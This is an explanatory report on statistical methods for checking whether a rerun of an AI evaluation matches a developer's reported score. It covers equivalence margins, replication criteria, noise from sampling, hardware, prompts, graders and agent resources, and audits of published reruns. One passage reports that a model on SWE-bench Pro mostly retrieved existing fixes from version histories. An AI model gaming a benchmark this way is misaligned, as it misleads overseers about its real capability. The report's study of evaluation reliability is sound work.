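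The index gives the three evaluations equal weight, so a serious fault in one can look modest in the overall score. Some hosts of GPT-OSS scored 22% on the tool-use tasks, against 37% for the reference. If such a host matched the reference exactly on the other two evaluations, its overall score would still be 86%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate score for each evaluation.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives hosts a set of tool-use tests. A host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% both on the share of tests the model passes at least once in several attempts and on the share it passes every time. For the full evaluations, OpenAI says only that a host getting "similar" results to the published ones is probably running the model correctly. It gives no number for how close the results must be, so two people could disagree about whether 62% and 60%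 are similar.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began its checks after users reported odd benchmark scores. Many of these cases came from misuse of the settings that control how the model picks its words, so Moonshot began enforcing the right ones. It then tested various hosts of its models and found widespread differences from its official service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a test suite that confirms a host enforces the right settings before measuring its scores. The document lists official scores, such as 98.4% on a mathematics exam averaged over 32 runs, but gives no tolerance around them. The whole suite took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, so cost seems a poor reason to skip repeat runs of similar tests.

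One part of Moonshot's checks does have a number. Its test of tool use compares the host's decisions with the official service's, request by request. The measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of requests where both services call a tool, and b and c are the numbers where only one does. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test with 2,000 requests, gives a rough acceptance threshold of 0.73. Replacing "calls a tool" with "gets the item right" gives the running example an F1 of 0.92, which passes easily.

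In figures from vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the official service for an earlier Kimi model called a tool in about 32% of 4,000 requests. At that rate, a host that called tools equally often overall could make the opposite decision on 17% of requests and still meet the 0.73 threshold. Some of this disagreement is probably random, since the official service would not always make the same decision if the requests were repeated. Publishing how often it does would help show how much.

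### Replication studies in science

Academic researchers have argued about these rules for longer. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), a group called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Nearly all of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect. The success rate of the replications depended on what counted as success:

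| Criterion | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The replication also found a significant effect | 36% |
| The replication team judged that the effect had replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lay inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% |
| The effect was significant when the two studies were combined | 68% |

Patil, Peng and Leek (2016) added another criterion in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* For each original study, they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where a replication's result should fall if the two differ only by chance. About 77% of the replications fell inside it. The same project's success rate could therefore be reported as anything from about a third to about three-quarters, depending on the criterion.

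Checking whether both results are statistically significant is a poor test of replication for evaluation scores. Suppose the 400 items are multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Both 62% and 60% are significantly better than guessing, so the result replicates under this rule, but it would also replicate if the regulator had got 30%.

The rule based on the replication's interval is more useful, but it leaves out the noise in the original score. The regulator's 95% interval, counting only run noise, is 57.8% to 62.2%. The developer's 62% is just inside, so the scores agree under this rule. Even if the two set-ups were identical, the developer's score would fall outside the interval about 17% of the time.

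The prediction interval corrects this by including the noise on both sides:

original result ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For the running example, the prediction interval is 58.9% to 65.1%, which includes 60%. It extends 3.1 points either side of its midpoint, the same as ISO's repeatability limit. Psychologists and testing laboratories have arrived at the same rule, and it has the same weakness. Small original studies have wide prediction intervals, so their results are hard to contradict.

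Simonsohn's *Small Telescopes* (2015) addresses the problem of small original studies. The title refers to an astronomer who claims to have seen a planet through a small telescope. If a larger telescope shows that any planet there must be too faint for the small telescope to have detected, the original claim loses its support, even if a planet exists. Simonsohn defines a small effect as one that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The replication contradicts the original if its estimate is significantly below this small effect. He recommends giving the replication 2.5 times the original's sample size.

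With the 400 multiple-choice questions, a small effect would be a score of roughly 28%, about 3 points above guessing. The regulator's 60% is far above this, so the original result stands. The rule works well for checking whether a study provided evidence that a model can do something at all. A regulator cannot use it to check whether the reported score was right, and its definition of "small" depends on the size of the original study, not on the consequences of a difference in scores.

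Repeat results are also hard to judge when the original study found no effect. This matters for AI because developers often report that a model gives no meaningful help with a dangerous task. Some replication projects counted such results as confirmed if the second study also found no significant effect. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out that two studies can nearly always meet this criterion if they are small enough. They used equivalence tests and Bayesian methods to reanalyse null results from projects in cancer biology, psychology and experimental philosophy, and found that many of the supposed successes were inconclusive.

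Suppose a developer gives a chatbot to 20 novices, withholds it from another 20, and finds that 30% of each group complete a task. A regulator repeats the study and gets the same result. In each study, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 28 points either side of zero, so neither study could rule out that the chatbot nearly doubles the success rate. Even combined, they could not rule out an increase of about 20 points. A regulator who wanted to confirm the developer's claim would have to say in advance how much help counts as meaningful.

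### The probability that the difference is inside the margin

Bayesian methods can report how probable it is that the true difference lies inside the declared margin. The calculation combines the data with a prior, which describes what the evaluator believed before the rerun. If the prior treats all differences as equally likely, the answer is approximately:

probability = Φ((δ − d) / SE) − Φ((−δ − d) / SE)

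In the running example, the probability that the true difference is within 5 points is about 97%. It is 90% for a 4-point margin and 49% for a 2-point margin. If the regulator had only the total scores, the probability for the 5-point margin would be 79%.

A probability is easier to explain to an official than a confidence interval, and it shows how close an undecided case came to passing. If the regulator requires a probability of at least 95%, the verdicts under this prior are almost the same as those from the two one-sided tests.

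The prior can also decide the outcome. An evaluator who believes that honest reruns usually agree closely might use a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Under this prior, the probability that the difference is within 5 points is almost 99% before anyone has run the model. A regulator who used it and required a probability of 95% would declare a match without any data. The evaluator therefore has to declare the prior along with the margin, and should check that data showing a large difference would change the verdict.

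### Which rules need a declared margin

The table compares the main rules, assuming each side runs the evaluation once and the discordance rate is 10%. For each rule, it shows the chance that a rerun passes in two cases, when the set-ups are identical and when the regulator's true score is 5 points lower.

| Rule | 62% and 60% | Identical, 400 items | Identical, 100 items | 5 points lower, 400 items | 5 points lower, 100 items |
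|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability limit or prediction interval | agree | 95% | 95% | 11% | 65% |
| Original inside the repeat's 95% interval | agree | 83% | 83% | 4% | 42% |
| At least 99% of the reference | fail | 65% | 56% | under 1% | 7% |
| Equivalence test with a 5-point margin | match | 87% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The equivalence test and its Bayesian version require a declared margin. MLPerf's 99% threshold is also a declared margin, but MLCommons applies it to the observed score instead of the true one. As a result, the threshold is very strict about real differences and unreliable for identical systems.

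The repeatability limit, the prediction interval and the host check by Artificial Analysis each imply a margin that nobody has stated. With 400 items, a true difference of about 5.7 points has a 5% chance of passing the repeatability limit, the same protection as an equivalence test with a margin of 5.7 points. The implied margin is about 8 points with 200 items and less than 2 with 4,000. A regulator who adopted one of these rules to avoid arguing about a margin would let the number of items determine it.

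## Controlled experiments: how much scores move when the model stays the same

The smallest margin a rerun can test depends on how much scores vary between repeats done in good faith. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by keeping the model the same and changing one part of the test at a time.

Some of the movement is random noise, which shrinks when both sides average more runs. The rest is systematic and comes from settings such as the prompt or the memory limit, which shift the expected score however many runs they average.

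### Random sampling

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open-weight models on mathematics exams 20 times each, changing only the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, scores moved by up to 15 points. In a larger comparison, most standard deviations were between 3 and 7 points on AIME, with ten seeds per model, and under 2 points on the 500 problems of MATH500, with only three seeds per model.

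Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did the same for agents that repair software. They tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are based on real problem reports from software projects. Each model ran ten times with each combination of two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures. Within a single set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

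These standard deviations determine the smallest margin that gives two identical set-ups an 80% chance of a match. If s is the standard deviation of one run's score and each side averages k runs:

smallest margin = 2.93 × √2 × s / √k

| Evaluation and model | Items | Standard deviation of one run | 1 run per side | 10 runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 30 | 4.8 | 19.9 points | 6.3 points |
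| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 30 | 6.3 | 26.1 points | 8.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral 2 | 500 | 1.1 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 500 | 1.8 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |

The discordance rate also follows from the standard deviation s, as 2ns². For the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks, the standard deviation was 1.5 points, so the discordance rate was about 22%. Wang's rule of thumb, p(1 − p), gives almost the same figure. This is more than twice the 10% in the running example, so a regulator rerunning an agent evaluation will probably need more runs than that example suggests.

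These standard deviations are rough estimates if researchers calculate them from total scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 coin-toss items and five runs, estimates from total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the spread within each item.

Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can change what the test measures. DeepSWE-Preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. The standard deviation was 1.0 point in both cases, so the lower temperature reduced the score by 11 points without reducing the noise. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature between 0 and 1, scores changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely words, changed them by up to 8 points.

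### Hardware, precision and batching

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, but its outputs still vary. Computers round to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

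*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of this variation to batching. A busy server processes more requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. The lab gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

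When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. A regulator with the model's weights can therefore remove this source of noise, but one who uses the model through the developer's servers needs the developer to remove it.

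In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 hardware configurations. These combined two processor types, two processor counts (two and four), and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the 7B DeepSeek model's score had a standard deviation across these configurations of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on MATH500. With a 32-bit format, which rounds much less, the standard deviations were zero and 0.12 points. The 32-bit format needs twice as much memory and time.

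When a model samples its words at random, these hardware effects seem to average out. Yuan and colleagues also ran the 7B model at temperature 0.7 and averaged its AIME scores on each of six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs each and 0.4 points with 64. Given the seed variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model, chance alone would produce about 1.6 and 0.8 points, so changing the hardware seems to affect scores about as much as changing the seed.

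Averaging does not work this way if each side repeats runs at temperature zero on a machine that always gives the same output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats on the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical text, but only 41% of outputs matched between formats. Ten repeats in one format would therefore contain no more information than one, and any difference in score between the formats would remain. The developer should document the number format, even though different text can still earn the same mark.

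Hochlehnert and colleagues report larger hardware effects from running the same models on five computer clusters. Average AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of the variation is probably due to chance. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and each cluster's average covers ten seeds, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even if the hardware had no effect.

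### Prompt wording and answer format

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also move the score. *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026) applies such changes to widely used benchmarks and tests both open-weight and commercial models. It reports that performance fell by up to about 21% and that the changes accounted for up to half of the total variation in performance.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Another model wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats in the tools' data. Most models coped well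 with faulty tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were paraphrased.

The same researchers ran every task five times with nothing changed, at temperature zero where they could set it. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. The discordance rate is (1 − C)/2, where C is this average, so at a consistency of 0.8, two runs would disagree on 10% of tasks on average. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a stronger model will be less noisy than its predecessor.

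Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored lower without their chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. They recommend checking whether mathematical answers are equivalent instead of requiring an exact text match, so that the format of an answer does not affect its score.

Prompt wording can cause random or systematic variation, depending on how the developer and regulator choose their prompts. If the developer uses one prompt and the regulator another, the difference affects every run. If both draw prompts at random from the same list of paraphrases, wording becomes another source of noise that averages out. To check a reported score, the regulator should use the developer's exact prompt. Paraphrases are more useful for checking whether the developer's conclusion depends on that wording.

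### Evaluation software and automated graders

An evaluation software package can combine the prompt template, the program that runs the model and the rule for finding the answer in its output. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two such packages on AIME 2024, using the same hardware, settings and three seeds. One model scored 26.6% with both packages, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. With so few problems and seeds, the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

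A more precise way to compare scoring rules is to save one set of answers and mark it with both programs. Because the answers are the same, any difference in the score comes from the marking. This takes little compute, since nobody has to run the model again.

Language models that grade free-text answers add another source of error. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that error bars usually omit the effects of the choice of grader model and grading prompt. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because more items narrow the interval without correcting the shift caused by the choice of grader. Intervals that allowed for the grader's effect still contained the true value 95%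 of the time.

If the regulator's grader accepts an extra 3% of all answers, otherwise identical set-ups will have a true difference of 3 points, and showing a match within 5 points will take more than four times as many items. Using the same grader model, version and prompt would avoid this difference.

When both sides use the same grader, they also share its mistakes. If it wrongly rejects many correct answers, their scores may match but both be too low. The regulator could also have people check a sample of the grader's marks, to test whether the score is right as well as repeatable.

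### Tools, time and memory for agents

Agent runs have more opportunities to diverge because each action affects what the agent sees next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests models on professional work in business software. On one task, the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 across runs, even though the researchers reset the software to an identical state each time.

The computer the agent works on also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

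Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model could also use methods the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages, and its score rose by almost 4 points. In a smaller experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

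Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure the effect. For models that reason at length, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low token limits cut answers off early and reduced scores.

Access to information caused the largest change among these agent experiments. In 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, hid the projects' version histories and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor's automated audit found that in 63% of its successful solutions, Opus had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. If a developer allowed this access and a regulator did not, their scores for the same model could differ by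 14 points or more even if neither made an arithmetic mistake.

### How to show that a setting does not matter

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher cut-off, chosen so that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". Anthropic supports a cut-off of three times the recommended resources with a p-value of 0.40. Allowing some headroom is sensible, but showing that the headroom has no important effect on scores would require an equivalence test.

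*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a good example to follow. Some companies reveal a model's probabilities for only the most likely next tokens. The audit tested whether this cut-off distorts measurements of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers first derived a mathematical limit on the distortion, then preregistered a margin of 0.02 on a measure of calibration error and applied TOST to paired results from four set-ups. The largest difference was 0.00006, so the cut-off made no practical difference in those set-ups.

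The audit also produced the other two possible verdicts. Three further comparisons, which used 198 science questions and a margin of 0.015 on a different measure of confidence, were all undecided. One of them tested a change of temperature. Its interval excluded zero, so the change probably had an effect, but there was not enough data to tell whether the effect was small enough to ignore. Changing how the software combined probabilities into a single confidence figure moved the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, which the researchers classed as non-equivalent.

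A developer could use this method to identify settings that the regulator does not have to copy exactly. For example, it could run the evaluation with two levels of memory and test whether the scores differ by less than 1 point. This margin should be much narrower than the margin for the regulator's rerun, because several small differences in settings can add up.

### What the margin should cover

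The table summarises the movement in these experiments and how a regulator could deal with it.

| Source | Size in these experiments | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 agent tasks | random | more runs |
| Hardware and batching | standard deviation of about 1 point on 500 maths problems, up to 9 on 30 | mostly random when the model samples | more runs, or identical calculations |
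| Temperature | up to 15 points | systematic | same setting |
| Prompt wording | up to about 21% | systematic if each side uses a different prompt | same prompt |
| Scoring software | 0 and 4.5 points for two models | systematic, though chance may explain the gap | mark the same answers with both |
| Memory and processor limits | 1.5 to 6 points | systematic | same guaranteed amount and cut-off |
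| Internet and version history | 14 to 21 points | systematic | same access |

The margin does not need a separate allowance for random noise, because the confidence interval already accounts for it. Documentation can remedy most of the systematic differences. A developer can record its prompt, temperature, token limit, grader and tool access, and a regulator can copy them.

The margin should cover the small systematic differences that remain after both sides have matched their settings as well as they can. For example, the regulator may have different processors, or its requests may reach the developer's servers at a busier time. These experiments do not measure such differences directly. The closest evidence is from Anthropic, which found that Terminal-Bench scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource limits, although some of that variation was probably noise.

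If the remaining difference really is 2 points, a 2-point margin would be too narrow, but a 5-point margin would be practical with 400 items and two runs per side at 10% discordance.

A margin wide enough to cover settings that regulators fail to match could also let overstated scores pass. The change in temperature alone moved DeepSWE-Preview's score by 11 points. If a regulator allowed 12 points to cover such differences, a developer that had overstated its score by 8 points would still get a match about 80% of the time, given the precision of the paired 400-item rerun.

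A wide margin also doesn't detect errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer's reported score on a hacking test is 6 points too low, and the regulator's stricter memory limits also lower the model's score by 6 points. The two scores will agree on average, and even a very narrow margin will not reveal either error. If the regulator cannot match a setting, it should run the evaluation both ways where possible and report how much the setting changes the score.

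### From public benchmarks to private safety tests

These experiments mostly use public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and office work, while findings about dangerous capabilities are often based on private tests. The most detailed hardware results come from small open-weight models, and Yuan and colleagues did no large-scale tests on models above 70 billion parameters. Wang's data come only from evaluations that mark answers as correct or incorrect. These results don't establish how much scores would move in, for example, a study of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory.

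Scores could move more or less than they did in these studies. If a model fails nearly every task, its score has little room to vary in percentage points. Long tasks may be noisier, because small early differences have more time to grow. The largest changes in these studies come from the most sensitive of many models and benchmarks, so they probably overstate what a regulator would usually see.

Most of the experiments also change one setting at a time. In a real rerun, the prompt, grader and memory limit may all differ at once, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. For example, a low token limit might matter little when the prompt asks for short answers but a great deal when it asks the model to show its working. A regulator who wants the combined effect has to test the two complete set-ups on the same model.

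## Observation: what published reruns and equivalence claims show

When two organisations publish different scores for the same model, often nobody has recorded which settings differed. The public record therefore shows what a regulator will face better than controlled experiments do.

### Three models rerun on fourteen benchmarks

HELM is a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University with published results for each item. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three small open-weight models from 2023 (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on fourteen of these benchmarks. They checked how often their score for an item was identical to the official one. They could pair the items in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

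The other three comparisons all used the Entity-Matching benchmark, which draws on a dataset of product listings. Each side had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but the two sets had no questions in common. HELM selects items at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones. A newer version of a common data-processing library ordered the table's rows differently, so the same seed produced a different selection.

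An evaluator who matched the items by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions, and comparing the total scores might not have revealed the mistake. If a model's true score is 62%, two separate samples of 1,000 items have about a 50% chance of matching within 5 points. Batzner and colleagues caught the problem because they matched items by a code computed from the text of each question and its correct answer. A regulator could ask a developer for these codes before the rerun, without either side revealing the questions.

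In another comparison, the official result was the faulty one. Pythia officially scored zero on a test of reasoning from written rules because every recorded answer was blank. The company that hosted the model for HELM had returned text, but each answer began with a line break, and HELM's settings cut answers off at the first line break. In the rerun, the model gave real answers and got a few right. If its rerun score had been 3%, say, the two results would have been only 3 points apart and could have passed a 5-point margin, even though the official score was based on blank answers. Reading a sample of the answers would have exposed the fault.

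The third case looks more like ordinary noise. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the marks agreed 92.0% to 92.7% of the time for all three models. The settings specify random sampling at temperature 1.0. Two runs would agree half the time on an item that a model has a 50% chance of getting right, so 92% agreement would result if 16% of the items were like this and the marks on the rest never changed.

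However, some of the 8% disagreement is probably systematic rather than due to chance. The settings specified five answers per question, but the official record contains only one. The rerun had five, which gave it more chances on the measure that counts a question as correct if any of its answers is correct.

An agreement rate doesn't show how far apart two scores are. If the official run and the rerun disagree on 8% of items, their scores could be identical because the changes cancel out, or 8 points apart because every change went in the same direction. With a 5-point margin, the first case might be a match and the second a mismatch. The evaluator needs to know how many items changed from correct to incorrect and how many changed from incorrect to correct.

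Batzner and colleagues also found smaller disagreements, mostly for Pythia, that they could not fully explain. They suspect the software that ran the model, but the records do not show whether the two sides used the same numerical precision, or even exactly the same copy of the model. Such gaps are normal in their wider database of evaluation results, where 98% of entries do not identify the service that ran the model.

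### When organisations publish different scores

The same database contains two scores, 63.7% and 48.8%, for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The difference came from the evaluation software. The database keeps both as valid records, and readers have to decide whether they are comparable. A regulator would have to find out which one supports the developer's claim.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, looked for disagreements between reported scores across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They took the scores from the database that Batzner and colleagues describe, so the two projects are not independent sources. They flagged a disagreement when the highest and lowest reported scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is 5 points for a score between 0% and 100%.

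Of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party, so there was no other party's score to compare it with. Among the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporter, 7.2% broke the 5% rule. The share was 52% (94 of 181) in the narrower set of cases where several organisations had reported a score on the same metric.

Some of the gaps are very large. Three organisations' reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these two organisations may simply have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software can also confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would make disagreement look more common than it is.

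They acknowledge that the 5% rule ignores random variation. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on the number of items. If two identical set-ups had a discordance rate of 10%, the rule would flag them as different about 37% of the time with 30 items, 8% with 100 and 0.1% with 400. If the true difference were exactly 5 points, the rule would miss it about half the time, however many items the test had. An equivalence test would miss it at most 5% of the time.

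The 52% figure shows that two published scores with the same model and benchmark name often do not measure the same thing. It does not estimate how often a developer's score would fail a careful rerun, because few of these organisations were trying to copy each other's set-ups, and people may be more likely to publish a second score when it differs from the first.

Direct comparisons between developers' and outsiders' results are rarer still. Reuel and colleagues found results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark, about 0.4% of the total. For these, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the limit on answer length, and the outsiders' entries contained about 17% of them. Developers may have published some settings in places the database does not cover, but a regulator starting from these records would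 have to guess the missing ones.

Developers do not often rerun each other's models either. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up for only eight of the reports.

### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. Companies and researchers often say that a compressed model performs as well as the original, which is an equivalence claim. Singh audited 16 of these claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation.

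None of the 16 declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None released item-by-item results for the tasks their claims covered, although three did for other tasks. Without those results, nobody outside the company can run a paired comparison. Singh estimates that they would take up a few megabytes for a typical benchmark, so storage costs don't justify withholding them.

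Singh could not assess five of the claims with this method. In two cases the main evidence was a chart with no readable numbers. Singh concluded that 10 of the other 11 claims rested on evaluations with enough items to test a 2-point margin. Singh stresses that the audit does not show that any claim is false. A compressed model can be as good as the original even if nobody has published adequate evidence for it.

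The audit also shows how much the wording of a declaration can matter. Singh had registered a margin of 2 points in advance, but the protocol added "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". Although no claim stated one, Singh for a while took each claim's margin to be the largest score difference its source reported. These differences were typically much smaller than 2 points, so the number of claims with too few items rose from one to five. Singh then set one of the five aside for a separate reason, published a count of four, and withdrew it ten days later. The final count was one, as in the first analysis. A regulator's declaration should give a single figure for each evaluation and contain no clause that lets anyone derive another from the results.

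Singh describes 2 points as the margin the field implicitly uses, but that convention does not establish that a 2-point drop is harmless. The tolerances in these projects vary widely. Batzner and colleagues looked for any change in an item's mark, while Reuel and colleagues allowed 5 points on every benchmark. The study of AI mathematics tutors discussed earlier tried both 5 and 10 points and reached very different conclusions depending on the margin. These choices partly reflect different purposes. Someone looking for software faults wants to see every change, while someone deciding whether to use a cheaper model can ignore small ones. These figures give a regulator little reason to prefer 2 points to 5 for a safety test.

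### Correcting the sample sizes

Singh's sample sizes are too small because, as described earlier, Singh uses a one-sided value for both the risk of a false match and the risk of a missed match, but justifies it only for the first. The right number of items is about 39% higher throughout. The table gives the corrected figures for a 2-point margin and 80% power, using the median discordance Singh found for each benchmark.

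| Benchmark | Median discordance | Singh's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 9.2% | 1,416 | about 1,960 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

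GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which would be enough by Singh's figure but is too few by the corrected one.

The correction also changes one result of the audit. Singh flagged only one claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method. The paper's evaluation had 1,838 items, and Singh calculated that it needed 2,010. The paper did not report its discordance rate, so Singh estimated one from similar comparisons and found that the evaluation would have been large enough if the rate was in the lower part of the plausible range. With the correction, the evaluation needed about 2,780 items, or about 1,890 at the lower quartile of that range, so it was too small in either case. The other ten claims still pass.

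### Small net differences, many changed answers

Singh based the audit's estimates on 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median discordance rate was 12%, while the median difference in score was only 2.2 points. Most of the changes cancelled out because the compressed model got some items wrong that the original had got right, and got others right that the original had got wrong.

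Some of the comparisons come from a public leaderboard of models from around 2023, many of them compressed by volunteers. The rest come from Llama 3.1 models that the software company Red Hat compressed and tested itself.

| | Leaderboard models | Red Hat models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median score difference | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
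| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

About 70% of the comparisons were neither equivalent within 2 points nor significantly different. Nearly all of these would be undecided under the three verdicts used here. Newer compression methods changed fewer answers, but their share of inconclusive comparisons was no lower. Eleven comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different, like the 4,000-item rerun in the earlier example.

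Identical scores did not always establish equivalence either. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test with 198 geography questions, where the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others, so both versions scored 42.9%. For geography questions in general, the 90% interval for the difference in scores is about 6.9 points either side of zero, which is too wide to show a match within 5 points.

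Singh also compressed the same models five times with GPTQ, changing only the random sample of text that GPTQ uses to decide how to round a model's numbers. One small Llama model's score on the 14,042 questions of MMLU varied by 6.4 points across the five versions, far more than the choice of questions could explain. If a developer compresses its model again after the original evaluation, a regulator who reruns the evaluation may be testing a measurably different model under the same name.

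### One answer rule and a gap of 33 points

The largest change in Singh's study came from how answers were scored, not from compression. The standard software for GSM8K has two rules for finding the final answer in a model's output. A small Qwen model scored 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% when Singh marked the same 1,000 outputs with a more flexible program. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, and the strict rule rejected those answers.

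In a follow-up on 200 of the problems, the model scored 57.5% with the reference set-up. Singh then changed one part of the set-up at a time and counted the problems that the model newly got wrong and newly got right. We can use these counts to calculate what result an equivalence test with a 5-point margin would have given.

| Change to the set-up | New score | Lost | Gained | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Verdict |
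|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples sent as separate messages | 51.5% | 30 | 18 | 0.3 to 11.7 | undecided |
| No chat template | 47.5% | 42 | 22 | 3.5 to 16.5 | undecided |
| Software's default settings | 49.5% | 38 | 22 | 1.7 to 14.3 | undecided |
| Strict answer rule | 12.0% | 91 | 0 | 39.7 to 51.3 | mismatch |

Only the strict answer rule produced a clear mismatch. The other changes lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, but 200 items are too few to show that the true drop exceeds 5 points. A regulator who treated "undecided" as a pass would have accepted all three.

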